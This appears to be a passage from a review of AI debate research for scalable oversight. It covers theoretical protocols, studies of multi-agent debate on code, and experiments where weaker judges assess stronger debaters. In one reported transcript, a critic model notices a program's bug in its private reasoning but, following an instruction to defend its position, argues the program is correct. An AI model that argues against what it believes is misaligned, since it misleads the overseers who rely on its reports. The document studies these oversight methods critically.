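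An example adapted from Barnes and Christiano shows why prover-estimator debate helps. Both debaters can show that a very large number has prime factors other than itself, but neither can find them. The proposer argues that the number has none, because there are none below a certain size X and none above it. In an ordinary debate, the critic would have to say which half of this argument is wrong, which it couldn't do reliably without finding the factors. In prover-estimator debate, the critic instead gives each half a probability of 50%. The proposer then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong, which is just as hard. The critic wins if neither side can locate a flaw.

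Honest proposers with delicate arguments are at a disadvantage. Suppose a correct argument has 1,000 steps and needs all of them. The critic can say that each step is 99.9% likely to be true and still maintain that the conclusion is false, because 1,000 chances of 0.1% add up to 100%, which is consistent with exactly one step being false in every case. The proposer would have to show that 99.9% is too low for some particular step, but the difference is too small to build a case on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of its parts must not have a large effect on whether the original claim is true.

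Under this condition they prove two guarantees. An honest proposer wins against any critic, however powerful, if it can find a stable way to split its claim into parts it can solve. An honest critic with computing power not much greater than its opponent's wins on average against a dishonest proposer, even if the proposer's argument is unstable or obfuscated. If the proposer can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol leads to the claim's rejection. It allows some false rejections in order to avoid false acceptances.

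"On average" means across a range of questions, so the critic may still lose on a few. The guarantee also depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here the proposer, commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The critic has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy, but the right reply may depend on the proposer's strategy in complicated ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct this reply by letting the proposer play repeatedly against itself, which they can only do once its strategy is fixed.

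The 2025 preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities (how likely one part is, given the others), and its main theorem didn't hold under that definition. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error in the proof and corrected it by using the probability of each part taken separately. The July 2026 version lists them as co-authors.

### Rejecting arguments that one error could overturn

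In October 2026, the three of them and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their running example, an AI system has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption, and the proposer has to defend the assumption. Li and colleagues suppose that people would accept it if a majority of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Each part of the argument is then a claim about one published paper.

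Suppose the proposer lists two thirds of the papers as supporting the assumption, when in fact there is no majority for it. At most half of the papers support it, so the proposer has misreported at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. If the critic picks one of the listed papers at random, its chance of picking a misreported one is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4, even if it knows nothing about the papers.

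Now suppose the proposer claims that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption. A single misreported paper would overturn the majority, and a random check would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The critic has no good way to search for that paper, but the protocol lets it object instead that the conclusion depends too much on individual papers. If the objection is right, the proposer loses at once, even if all 50 papers do support the assumption.

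Li and colleagues make this precise for other kinds of argument with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. The critic gives each part i of the argument a weight t_i of zero or more, so that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight across all parts that meets this condition. When 66 of 99 papers are listed as supporting, at least 17 have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the critic can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. When 50 of 99 are listed, one error is enough to overturn the majority, so each listed paper needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

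The critic also uses the weights to choose a part, picking part i with probability t_i/ρ. If the proposer's conclusion is wrong, the proposer's errors form a set that could overturn the conclusion, since correcting them would do so. This set has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so the critic picks one of the errors with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

The debate then moves to the chosen paper, and the proposer has to split its claim about that paper. With three levels and a ρ of no more than 4 at each, the critic reaches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. A single debate will therefore usually fail to expose the lie. But an honest proposer never loses if the human's answers are reliable, so one lost debate is enough to show that a proposer is dishonest. With about 190 repetitions, the probability of exposing a lie is 95%. The number of repetitions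 depends on 4^3 = 64, whereas checking everything would require someone to go through 970,299 claims.

Honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides here, as it is in doubly-efficient debate. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the guarantee in prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but their paper is purely theoretical. They assume that the proposer can solve all the parts and can split its claim so that ρ stays low at every level. They also assume that everyone agrees beforehand on a simple rule for combining the parts, such as a majority vote, and that people can tell whether a split is valid.

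Mathematical proofs do badly under this protocol. If a proof needs all of its 1,000 steps, a single error would invalidate it, and ρ is 1,000. Li and colleagues defend the restriction by saying that an argument is suspect if every step relies on imprecise human judgement and one wrong judgement would invalidate the whole argument. That seems right for a literature review, but it is a weaker reason to exclude a formal proof, because a computer can check each step without human judgement.

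### What a protocol cannot do if it can only ask

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better than theirs. In such a protocol, the judge and the debaters can ask a human yes-or-no questions but cannot examine how the human reaches the answers.

Imagine two humans whose answers define what is true. The first agrees with every claim at the bottom of the proposer's argument. The second disagrees with a few of them, just enough to make the original claim false. A checker that asks about none of those few claims gets the same answers from both humans, so it can't tell whether the original claim is true. However the checker spreads its questions, the second human's disagreements can fall on a set of claims that receives at most a 1/ρ^d share of the questions, where d is the number of levels. A checker that asks m questions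 therefore has at most an m/ρ^d chance of noticing the difference.

A checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions to give the right verdict at least 95% of the time with either human. With three levels, that is 58 questions when ρ is 4, and 112,500 when every claim rests on 50 of 99 papers. The bound holds even when the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest critic's help. The total includes questions that the critic asks and questions whose answers the critic has to predict. The bound therefore also applies to doubly-efficient debate, even though the human there gives only one final ruling.

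Counting primes shows how much the black-box assumption matters. Each split produces two counts that both have to be right, so ρ is 2, and over 40 splits ρ^d is 2^40. Someone who could only ask "is this number prime?" would have to ask about nearly all of the 1.1 trillion numbers. Mathematicians can count the primes in about a million steps because they know how primes are distributed and don't have to test every number.

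Complexity theorists have powerful protocols that exploit the inner structure of a computation in this way. Li and colleagues write that applying these protocols to human judgement would require someone to "read the code" that implements it, which they think is implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about how people judge could still improve on their result. The critic may also be able to exploit the proposer's limited computing power.

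### How little the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so it also matters how much of a debate they have to look at. *Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question or the debaters' statements, that a judge has to inspect to reach the right verdict. For practically every problem that debate can decide in theory, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so it is around 20 for a question of a million bits.

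In the proof, the two debaters narrow the computation to one step that the judge can check. Suppose the answer can be computed by a circuit of a million logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the critic's message, which takes 20 bits because a million is just under 2^20, and then looks up that gate's two inputs and its output in the proposer's list. From these 23 bits, the judge can tell whether the critic is right.

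For harder problems, the debaters first hold a full debate. The proposer then writes out, gate by gate, how the judge's own program would evaluate that debate, and the critic again points to one gate. The number of bits the judge inspects can't be reduced much further. A judge that inspects 20 bits, choosing each one based on what it has read so far, can reach only about a million different positions across all its possible runs. If a question were longer than that and every bit could affect the answer, the judge would sometimes miss a bit that mattered.

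Both debaters have unlimited computing power in this model. The proposer can fill in millions of gates, or far more, and the critic always finds a wrong one if there is one. Debate reduces how much the judge has to read, but not the debaters' work. The paper lists as an open problem whether a similar figure holds for debaters with limited computing power.

### What the judge still has to get right

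Reading fewer bits does not make the judge more accurate. The judge in the circuit example applies a fixed rule to three bits and never makes a mistake, but a human who rules on the last claim of a debate may well make one. Because the whole verdict depends on that claim, nothing else in the argument can correct the mistake. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the human's answer as correct. Their theorem guarantees that the debate finds the conclusion human judgement supports, which is true only if that judgement is sound.

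Small error rates matter when the protocol needs many debates. In the example with three levels, an honest proposer would have to win all of about 190 debates. If people get 1% of the final questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the proposer has about an 85% chance of losing at least one debate. Asking several people each question would reduce this problem, unless they all share the same misconception.

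The judge also has to decide whether the parts together support the conclusion. For example, most published papers may support an assumption because they all used the same faulty data. Every claim about an individual paper could then survive scrutiny even though the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this problem by letting the critic dispute how the argument was split. The debate could then move to which answer the stated parts support, instead of to one of the parts.

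Irving and colleagues give an example in which the debaters narrow a proof of thousands of pages to a single inference about functors, a concept from abstract algebra that the judge has never heard of. The judge might still see that the conclusion follows from three statements that both sides accept. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether people could do this reliably, or whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw.

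Irving is more hopeful about the wider problem than some prominent critics. In August 2026, at the ILIAD III conference, he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, for 90 minutes. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that he expected superalignment, the task of making AI systems safe when they are much smarter than people, to be beyond current human institutions. Irving signalled strong disagreement, and the two later discussed scalable oversight in depth.

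Even a judge who never made mistakes would need an argument to examine, and experts often know things they can't break down into steps. Barnes and Christiano think there are far more cases where an expert can justifiably be 90% confident than cases where the expert could write out an argument that a layperson can check. A physicist may trust an approach because it has worked well on similar problems. An AI system that has learned from a vast number of examples may have even more knowledge of this kind. If its answer rested on such knowledge, the critic would have no smaller claim to pick out and challenge.

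## Agents debating code translation and code summaries

A single failing input can show that a program translation is wrong, but a one-sentence summary of a program can't be tested by running it. Chun and colleagues tested the same debate procedure on both tasks. Debate improved little on specialised single-model methods for translation, but by one measure it roughly doubled their score for summaries. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers scored the two tasks and what they compared debate with, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that debate helps most where no test can settle the answer.

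### Three agents and a judge without tests

In each of three stages, three agents speak in turn. The first gives an answer and explains it. The second reads this, says whether it agrees, and gives its own answer with reasons. The third does the same after reading both. A judge then picks the most acceptable answer, which becomes the starting point for the next stage. For a translation, the agents translate the program, then correct its syntax, then correct errors of meaning. For a summary, they decide what it should convey, such as what the code does or how to use it, then write it, then refine it.

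Chun and colleagues used one model for all four roles, with a different prompt for each. They used GPT-4o for both tasks, as well as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for translations and CodeLlama-7B for summaries. The translation task covers 1,228 Python and Java programs from the CodeNet, AVATAR and EvalPlus datasets. The summary task covers 1,330 pieces of Python and Java code.

The study uses multi-agent debate, even though it includes a judge. The agents have no assigned sides, gain nothing by winning, and may adopt one another's answers. The judge is as capable as they are and sees the same code. The study also has no baseline in which the judge answers alone, so it can't show whether the arguments made the judge more accurate.

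The judge is prompted to consider whether a translation keeps the program's behaviour, but it cannot run any code. Only the researchers ran the tests, which they used to score the final answers.

### How many translations passed

Chun and colleagues compared debate with three methods that use a single model. Chain-of-thought prompts the model once to reason step by step. Self-consistency collects five such answers and uses the most common one. PLTranslation, the specialised method, calls the model between four and five times per program on average.

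The table shows the percentage of translations that passed the tests, averaged across the three datasets and weighted by their size. The last two rows show variants of the debate that the researchers added after studying its failures.

| Method | Qwen, Python | Qwen, Java | GPT-4o, Python | GPT-4o, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 51 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| Self-consistency | 57 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
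| PLTranslation | 48 | 53 | 39 | 26 |
| Default debate | 48 | 52 | 36 | 36 |
| Debate with early termination | 63 | 65 | 41 | 45 |
| Debate with retries | 70 | 74 | 50 | 65 |

On CodeNet, default debate scored 3 to 8 points below PLTranslation. On AVATAR, it ranged from 18 points below to 6 above, depending on the model and language. Chun and colleagues call the two methods comparable on both datasets. On EvalPlus, debate beat PLTranslation in all four comparisons, by 3 to 35 points. It still isn't a good choice there, because in the Python column a single chain-of-thought prompt passed 61% with Qwen and 70% with GPT-4o, while debate passed 26% and 25%.

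Chun and colleagues attribute the zero scores to single-model prompts that produced no executable code in one direction of translation, which they describe as Java to Python in one passage and Python to Java in others. They see debate's success there as a sign that agents can correct one another's errors. But PLTranslation scored 26% in that direction with the same GPT-4o, so the model was able to do the task. Because two models both scored exactly zero on 614 programs, I suspect the prompt, or the way the researchers extracted code from the answers, more than the models' ability.

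Every method worked for translation in the other direction, but default debate did worse than a single chain-of-thought prompt for both models. With GPT-4o, even debate with retries did not beat the single prompt.

### What a summary score measures

Chun and colleagues scored the summaries in seven ways. BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L count the words or phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Three others convert both summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compare the lists. SIDE compares the summary with the code, so a poor human-written summary can't distort the score.

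None of these measures shows that a summary is true. Suppose the human summary of the Java division function is "divides a by b and rounds toward zero". The summary "divides a by b and rounds down" is false, but it scores 80 out of 100 on ROUGE-L because it repeats six of those eight words in order. "Returns the quotient, dropping any fraction" is true but scores 0 because it shares no words with the human summary. Measures based on meaning give paraphrases more credit, but they can still rate two sentences as similar when they differ in one crucial word.

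Default debate beat ASCS, the specialised summary method, in 23 of 28 comparisons (seven measures, two models and two languages). Most of the differences were modest. With GPT-4o on Python code, for example, debate scored higher than ASCS on BLEU (18.5 against 15.8) but lower on ROUGE-L (19.6 against 20.8). The gap was much larger on SIDE, where debate scored about 90 with both models and in both languages, while ASCS scored between 35 and 46.

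That jump is hard to interpret. On Python, GPT-4o scored 49.9 with a single prompt and 89.8 with debate, while CodeLlama-7B, a much weaker model, scored 90.5 when it debated with itself. Debate may double how well any model describes code, or it may change something else that affects the SIDE score, such as the length or form of the summary. The study has no ratings by programmers, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

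### Why summaries looked like the better case

The pattern also seems to hold for two other tasks in the study, in which models had to predict a program's output from its input, or an input from the output, without running the program. Default debate did worse than the specialised method in all six comparisons. Chun and colleagues suggest that debate may suit tasks with several plausible solutions better than tasks that need an exact answer or have to be checked by running code.

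Only the researchers had the tests, so the judge could check a translation no better than a summary and had to assess both by reading. The researchers scored translations more strictly. A translation fails if it produces one wrong output, whereas a false phrase may lower a summary's score by only a few points.

With GPT-4o, default debate also used about 7 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as PLTranslation, and 45 times as many as ASCS, which calls the model once per summary. Some of the larger gain on summaries may come from the extra computing.

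The judge's own verdicts also favoured summaries, finding no acceptable answer for 35% of the translations but only 6% of the summaries. The summaries may have been better, or a plausible summary may be easier to accept. Nobody established which summaries were correct, so we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

### How the debates failed

Chun and colleagues studied 786 debates in which the judge found no acceptable answer: 431 on translations, 79 on summaries and 276 on the two prediction tasks. In 465 of them, most agents agreed at the start and disagreed at the end. This happened in 80% of the failed translation debates and 63% of the failed summary debates. In another 219, the agents disagreed throughout, and in the remaining 102 they disagreed at first and then agreed on a bad answer.

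The most common cause in translation was answer drift, which accounted for 120 debates. The agents begin with the same answer, then find different faults in it and end up with different answers. With the division function, for example, all three might start from `a // b`. One agent then notices the rounding error and writes `int(a / b)`, while another divides the absolute values and restores the sign. Both repairs give -3 for (-7, 2), as Java does, but agents that can't run them may keep arguing about which repair is right.

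In 98 other translation debates, the agents agreed on the general answer but disagreed about details. In another 98, the judge's choice in an earlier round had steered the agents toward a possibly wrong answer. In 54, the agents responded so much to one another that they lost track of the original code. For summaries, Chun and colleagues name a false assumption shared by the agents as the leading cause, but they count 10 such debates, compared with 16 for answer drift and 18 for the judge's influence.

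These causes are less certain than the counts make them seem. The researchers looked for them only in failed debates, so agents may have moved from agreement to disagreement just as often in debates that ended well. The sorting was also rough. Two authors labelled a random sample of 260 debates by hand and found that 77% had moved from agreement to disagreement. After GPT-4o labelled the rest, the share across all 786 was 59%, a bigger difference than chance would explain.

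The 786 also include only failures that the judge noticed. With default debate, about 50% of Qwen's translations and 64% of GPT-4o's failed the tests, but the judge rejected only 35%. Even if every rejected translation was wrong, the judge accepted faulty translations amounting to at least 15% of Qwen's total and 29% of GPT-4o's. Accepting a faulty translation is the more worrying error for supervision, and the analysis of failed debates leaves it out.

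### Stopping early and trying again

Early termination ends the debate as soon as the judge finds an acceptable answer, before the agents can abandon it. The other variant, which Chun and colleagues call extended reflection, lets the judge declare that no agent has won. The judge then explains what is wrong with the answers, and the agents repeat the stage.

Early termination raised the pass rate across all translations from 50% to 64% with Qwen and from 36% to 43% with GPT-4o. Retries raised it to 72% with Qwen and 57% with GPT-4o. Scores for summaries changed less. With GPT-4o on Python code, retries raised BLEU from 18.5 to 23.9 and SIDE from 89.8 to 92.1. Early termination and retries both used fewer tokens than default debate.

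Neither variant gives the judge any new facts about the code, so the judge's opinion must have contained some information about which translations were correct. It is less clear whether the debate helped much. A single agent that retried after the same feedback might have done as well, but the study didn't test this.

Debate could improve a lot with a more reliable signal of which answers are right. Choi and colleagues tried a version of multi-agent debate in which an agent that reaches the right answer keeps it from then on. With one small model, average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%, compared with 77% for a majority vote. The method needs the ground truth, so this result is an upper limit. For programs, tests can supply part of that signal.

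### Letting the agents run tests

*DebateCoder* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) replaced the judge with test runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini each write a program for the same problem and correct it using the sample tests in the problem statement. Each then writes an input meant to break the other's program. The system runs both programs on these inputs, and the models compare the outputs and revise their code.

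On 300 problems from the APPS benchmark, Claude's final programs solved 57% of the introductory problems, 55% of the interview-level ones and 41% of the competition-level ones. An ordinary debate with a model as moderator reached 50%, 45% and 36%. A single model that revised its own work reached 57%, 54% and 35%, so the gain over that method was smaller except on competition-level problems.

On one problem, the ordinary debaters argued about how fast their programs would run, and the moderator chose the faster one. Neither side noticed that the code handled its input data wrongly. In the debate that used tests, running one revealed the error. Results also got worse when the researchers replaced the tests with verbal criticism or added a moderator.

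The test-guided debate uses half of the benchmark's own tests to decide when to stop and whether to keep a revision, and is scored on the other half. A user might not have such tests. The comparison also doesn't equalise the computation each method uses. Translation provides a trusted original program to check against. Without one, different outputs from two programs prove only that at least one of them is wrong.

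### Debate and voting at equal cost

In Chun and colleagues' default setup, debate used about 5 times as many tokens as self-consistency on translations and about 11 times as many on summaries. In most studies that give both methods similar budgets, debate loses its advantage.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small open models. Three agents debated for three rounds, and the control was a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Across four tasks in mathematics and general knowledge, average accuracy was 80.4% for a single answer, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for voting. Debate changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but voting improved accuracy as much. Debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting, because the agents repeatedly reread one another's answers.

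In one comparison, debate at first trailed voting by almost 2 points because long transcripts had filled the space available to some models, which then returned empty answers. The gap disappeared once the researchers fixed this. Researchers in other studies who don't check for this fault could easily mistake it for a weakness of debate.

The models also wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists, a task closer to summarising code. Three other models checked each claim against a reference article, which tests correctness more directly than measuring similarity to a human text. Of the claims that the article could confirm or contradict, 54.6% were right in single biographies and 55.6% after debate. The figure was 64.6% when nine independent biographies were pooled, though the pooling itself may account for some of that margin. Choi and colleagues found little change when agents debated summaries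 of news articles. The best agent's score for words shared with the reference rose from 26.9 to 28.3 over three rounds, compared with 27.6 for the best single agent. Neither study found a gain close to the doubling in SIDE.

Voting is hard to apply to programs because two correct programs rarely have the same text. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) therefore compared debate on programming tasks with a single chain-of-thought answer. They tested five debate methods, at about six calls each, on nine benchmarks with four models. No method was significantly better than chain-of-thought in more than 20% of the 36 combinations, and the methods did worse on programming than overall. With GPT-4o mini, Multi-Persona, the method that Chun and colleagues adapted, solved 63% of HumanEval problems, against 78% for chain-of-thought. Another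 debate method, AgentVerse, solved 86%, so the design of the debate matters a good deal.

Results from 2026 are mostly similar. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that debate among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting each model correct itself alone, and was no more accurate. In some cases, the final vote rejected correct answers that agents had already given. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single models and five multi-agent designs equal reasoning budgets. The single models did as well or better, unless something impaired their use of the text they were given. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), two of whom were Chun's co-authors, studied code review in *When Single Agent Is Enough*. They found that single agents matched and sometimes beat multi-agent systems at writing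 review comments and improving code.

Debate does sometimes score higher than voting with the same number of calls. *MADIAVE* (2025) reports 87.9% for debate and 86.7% for voting, at ten calls each, on inferring attributes that a description implies but does not state.

Cooperation may be part of the problem, since agents that tend to agree can drop a correct objection. But telling them to compete can make the results worse. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of different models look for errors in another model's answers, and a judge made the final decision. When the debaters had to defend opposite verdicts, four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better single model, on a measure that penalises missed errors more than false alarms. The debaters misstated the task's requirements and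 made overconfident claims, and the judge often believed them.

A third set of instructions, which asked the debaters to supply missing evidence and concede good points, worked better. In this version, the system also checked that their quotations matched the source exactly. It was the only version that beat the better single model on average, and it also beat voting with the same number of tokens. The judge in these experiments was no weaker than the debaters by design, and it could read everything they could. The losses from competition therefore provide little evidence about a weak judge who needs an opponent to find the faults.

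## Competition programming and grid puzzles with a weak judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published debate experiments in which the judge was weaker than the debaters. The judge could read the whole task and the proposed answer, so the critic had no hidden facts to pass on. Kenton and colleagues had found little or no gain from debate under that condition, but in these experiments debate clearly helped with three of five pairs of models and made no measurable difference with the other two.

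The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, and a single rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The judge saw neither the tests for the programs nor the correct grids for the puzzles.

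The critic was a second copy of the proposer's model, and it chose whether to agree or disagree with the answer. Neither side could change its position during the two rounds of speeches that followed. The judge came from the same model family. In consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer. Elasky and colleagues also tested a lone judge and a short debate that ended after the critic's opening statement.

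### Scoring a judge that accepts too much

Most of the proposed answers were right, so a judge could reach a respectable accuracy by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Each kind of answer gets its own F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong answers and one for right answers. In the score for wrong answers, a hit is a wrong answer that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right answer that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer that it accepts. In the score for right answers, a hit is a right answer that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a miss is a right answer that it rejects.

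Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 70%. Its F1 is 140/170 = 0.82 for right answers but 0 for wrong ones, because it never rejects any, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.41. A second judge rejects 20 of the 30 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. Its accuracy is 80%, its F1 scores are 0.86 and 0.67, and its macro-F1 is 0.76. The second judge is 10 points better in accuracy but 35 points better in macro-F1, so gains reported in macro-F1 can sound larger than the same gains reported in accuracy.

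A judge can also get a higher macro-F1 by rejecting more often, even at random. A commenter named Julian raised this objection under *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the team's online account of the work. The team replied with a calculation for its larger pair of Qwen models. A judge that accepted answers at random would score 0.498 at the acceptance rate seen in debate and 0.487 at the rate seen in consultancy. This difference of about one point is far too small to explain the results.

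### Three gains and two null results

| Debater | Judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 0.69 | 0.83 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.77 | 0.91 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.77 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 0.78 | 0.79 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 0.74 | 0.74 | -0.2 |

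The last two differences are not statistically significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only gains of more than about 3 to 5 points in those comparisons. The puzzle results are less precise than they look in the table because there were only 120 puzzles; for Gemini, the 95% interval runs from 6 to 23 points. In plain accuracy, the three clear gains are 7.6 points for the larger Qwen models, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus.

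In their February experiments, which used weaker models, Elasky and Nakasako had found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one. On an older set of ARC puzzles, with GPT-5-mini as debater and GPT-5-nano as judge, accuracy was 72.6% after a debate with one proposer and 78.0% after consultancy. Better models may explain why the later results differ, but the tasks also changed.

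The new gains came largely from fewer false acceptances. Their share of all verdicts fell by 7.3 percentage points with the larger Qwen models, 9.2 with Opus and 10.0 with Gemini, while the share of false rejections changed by less than 3 points. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, and the judge accepted roughly 61% of these after consultancy and 33% after debate. With Opus, the judge accepted about 70% of the wrong grids after consultancy and still accepted 47% after debate.

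Some of this improvement only undoes harm done by the consultant. The lone Opus judge wrongly accepted answers in 16.0% of its verdicts, compared with 27.7% under consultancy and 18.5% under debate. Debate therefore did not reduce false acceptances below the lone judge's level. It helped because false rejections fell from 21.0% to 0.8%, as the judge stopped rejecting correct grids that it couldn't work out by itself. With Gemini and the larger Qwen models, debate did reduce false acceptances below the lone judge's level.

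The choice of baseline matters even more in the olympiad mathematics problems that Elasky and colleagues added in June. With the gpt-oss models, debate scored 0.746, above consultancy at 0.682 but slightly below the judge alone at 0.750. With the smaller Qwen models, the judge alone also beat debate, 0.625 to 0.575. The paper itself leaves mathematics out because correct final answers often came with faulty reasoning, and wrong ones could come with a tidy argument that the critic endorsed.

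### A critic needs to be better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge working alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

The critic-judge gap, which measures the first condition, is the critic's macro-F1 minus the lone judge's. The critic's score is based on whether it agreed or disagreed with each answer. The table below gives approximate gaps, calculated from the paper's error counts. It also shows how much more accurate each debater was at verifying answers than at solving the tasks, and how much the critic's opening statement raised the lone judge's score.

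| Debater and judge | Verifying minus solving | Critic-judge gap | Gain from the critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 16 | 20 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 28 | 18 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 18 | 12 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 12 | -6 | -1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 11 | 1 | +2.3 |

A common argument for debate, that checking an answer is easier than producing one, isn't enough to show that debate will help a judge. The larger gpt-oss model solves 68% of the programming problems and, as critic, classifies 80% of the proposed programs correctly. But the smaller one, judging alone, classifies 83% correctly, so it gains nothing from the critic.

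The advantage in verifying was positive for all five pairings, but debate helped in only three, so a positive value doesn't predict success. Those three pairings had the largest values, so the size of the advantage might predict success, and five cases are too few to rule this out.

The judge's own ability to solve the tasks was a poor predictor of whether debate helped. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles and benefited a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and didn't benefit.

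Another experiment supports the first condition more directly. Elasky and colleagues kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen debates but replaced the judge with the debaters' own model. This stronger judge could already catch most of what the critic would have told it. Its score without debate was 0.80, up from the weaker judge's 0.66, while the score after debate stayed at about 0.83. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

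Simplifying the judge's prompt also shrank debate's advantage over consultancy. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence, trace an example, demand a concrete failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. With a simpler prompt, the original Qwen judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score after debate rose only from 0.83 to 0.85. This reduced the gain from debate to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate. They did not rerun the puzzles with a simpler prompt, so those gains may also depend partly on the wording.

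They think the sceptical instructions had led the judge to overrule correct programs, but that can explain only part of the improvement. Only 4.7% of the lone judge's verdicts were false rejections under the original prompt, and removing all of them would have raised its score from 0.66 to about 0.71. The simpler prompt raised it to 0.75, so the judge must also have caught more wrong programs. The two instructions that favoured acceptance may have lowered the score more than the sceptical ones did. For gpt-oss, however, the simpler prompt lowered every score by 2 to 7 points, partly because the judge more often returned verdicts in a broken format. Debate still did not improve that pairing's scores.

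### Two successes and a failure in full

The paper reproduces three debates in full. One concerns a puzzle that gives a 10 × 10 grid in two colours and asks for a 20 × 20 grid that extends its pattern. Opus 4.6 proposed a grid that had 165 of its 400 cells wrong and contained the small grid twice, in the top left and bottom right corners. After a consultancy, Opus 4.5 assumed the second copy was part of the rule, checked the grid against that assumed rule, and accepted the answer.

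In the debate, the critic noticed the second copy and saw that an example of the same size had no such copy in that corner. But it couldn't say what should be there instead, so it dropped the objection and agreed with the answer. The judge returned to the objection, confirmed that the grid contained two copies, concluded that each example contained only one, and rejected the answer with 70% confidence. The judge was right, although it never worked out the rule and went through only two of the five examples individually.

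The tree-building program discussed earlier, which accepted sums that were too small, is the paper's main example of success on code. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with exposing this fault, but the full transcript shows that the critic defended the program. While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out the correct limit and noted that the program might wrongly accept 2 nodes with a sum of 2. It then cited an instruction, "Always represent your position as correct", and argued that the program was correct.

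The judge found the failing three-node input itself. The critic's private reasoning may have helped, because it seems to have leaked into the debate. In the next speech, the proposer responds to a worry about the two-node case that isn't in the critic's finished speech.

The failed debate involves the gpt-oss models and a problem about blocking points on a square grid. The aim is to block the fewest points needed to ensure that no path of unit steps leads from inside a circle of radius n to the outside. For radii of 1, 2 and 3, the sample answers are 4, 8 and 16. The proposer's program rounds the radius up to a power of two and multiplies it by 4. This fits all three samples, but for a radius of 4 the program prints 16 when the right answer is 20.

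The critic was right that the program was incorrect, but its reasons were false. It claimed that the program multiplies the radius itself by 4, which the submitted code does not do. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the claim and added that the program prints 0 for a radius of 0. The submitted code handles 0 as a special case and correctly prints 1. Since the critic raised this case, the paper's own summary is wrong that the judge made it up, and so is the earlier account of this debate, which relied on that summary.

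The judge was right to dismiss the critic's objections but wrong to accept the program without an independent test. For a radius of 10, it used the program's output, 64, as the expected answer, but the correct answer is 56. If the critic had named a radius of 4, the judge would have had a useful case to check.

### Checking the critic or repeating it

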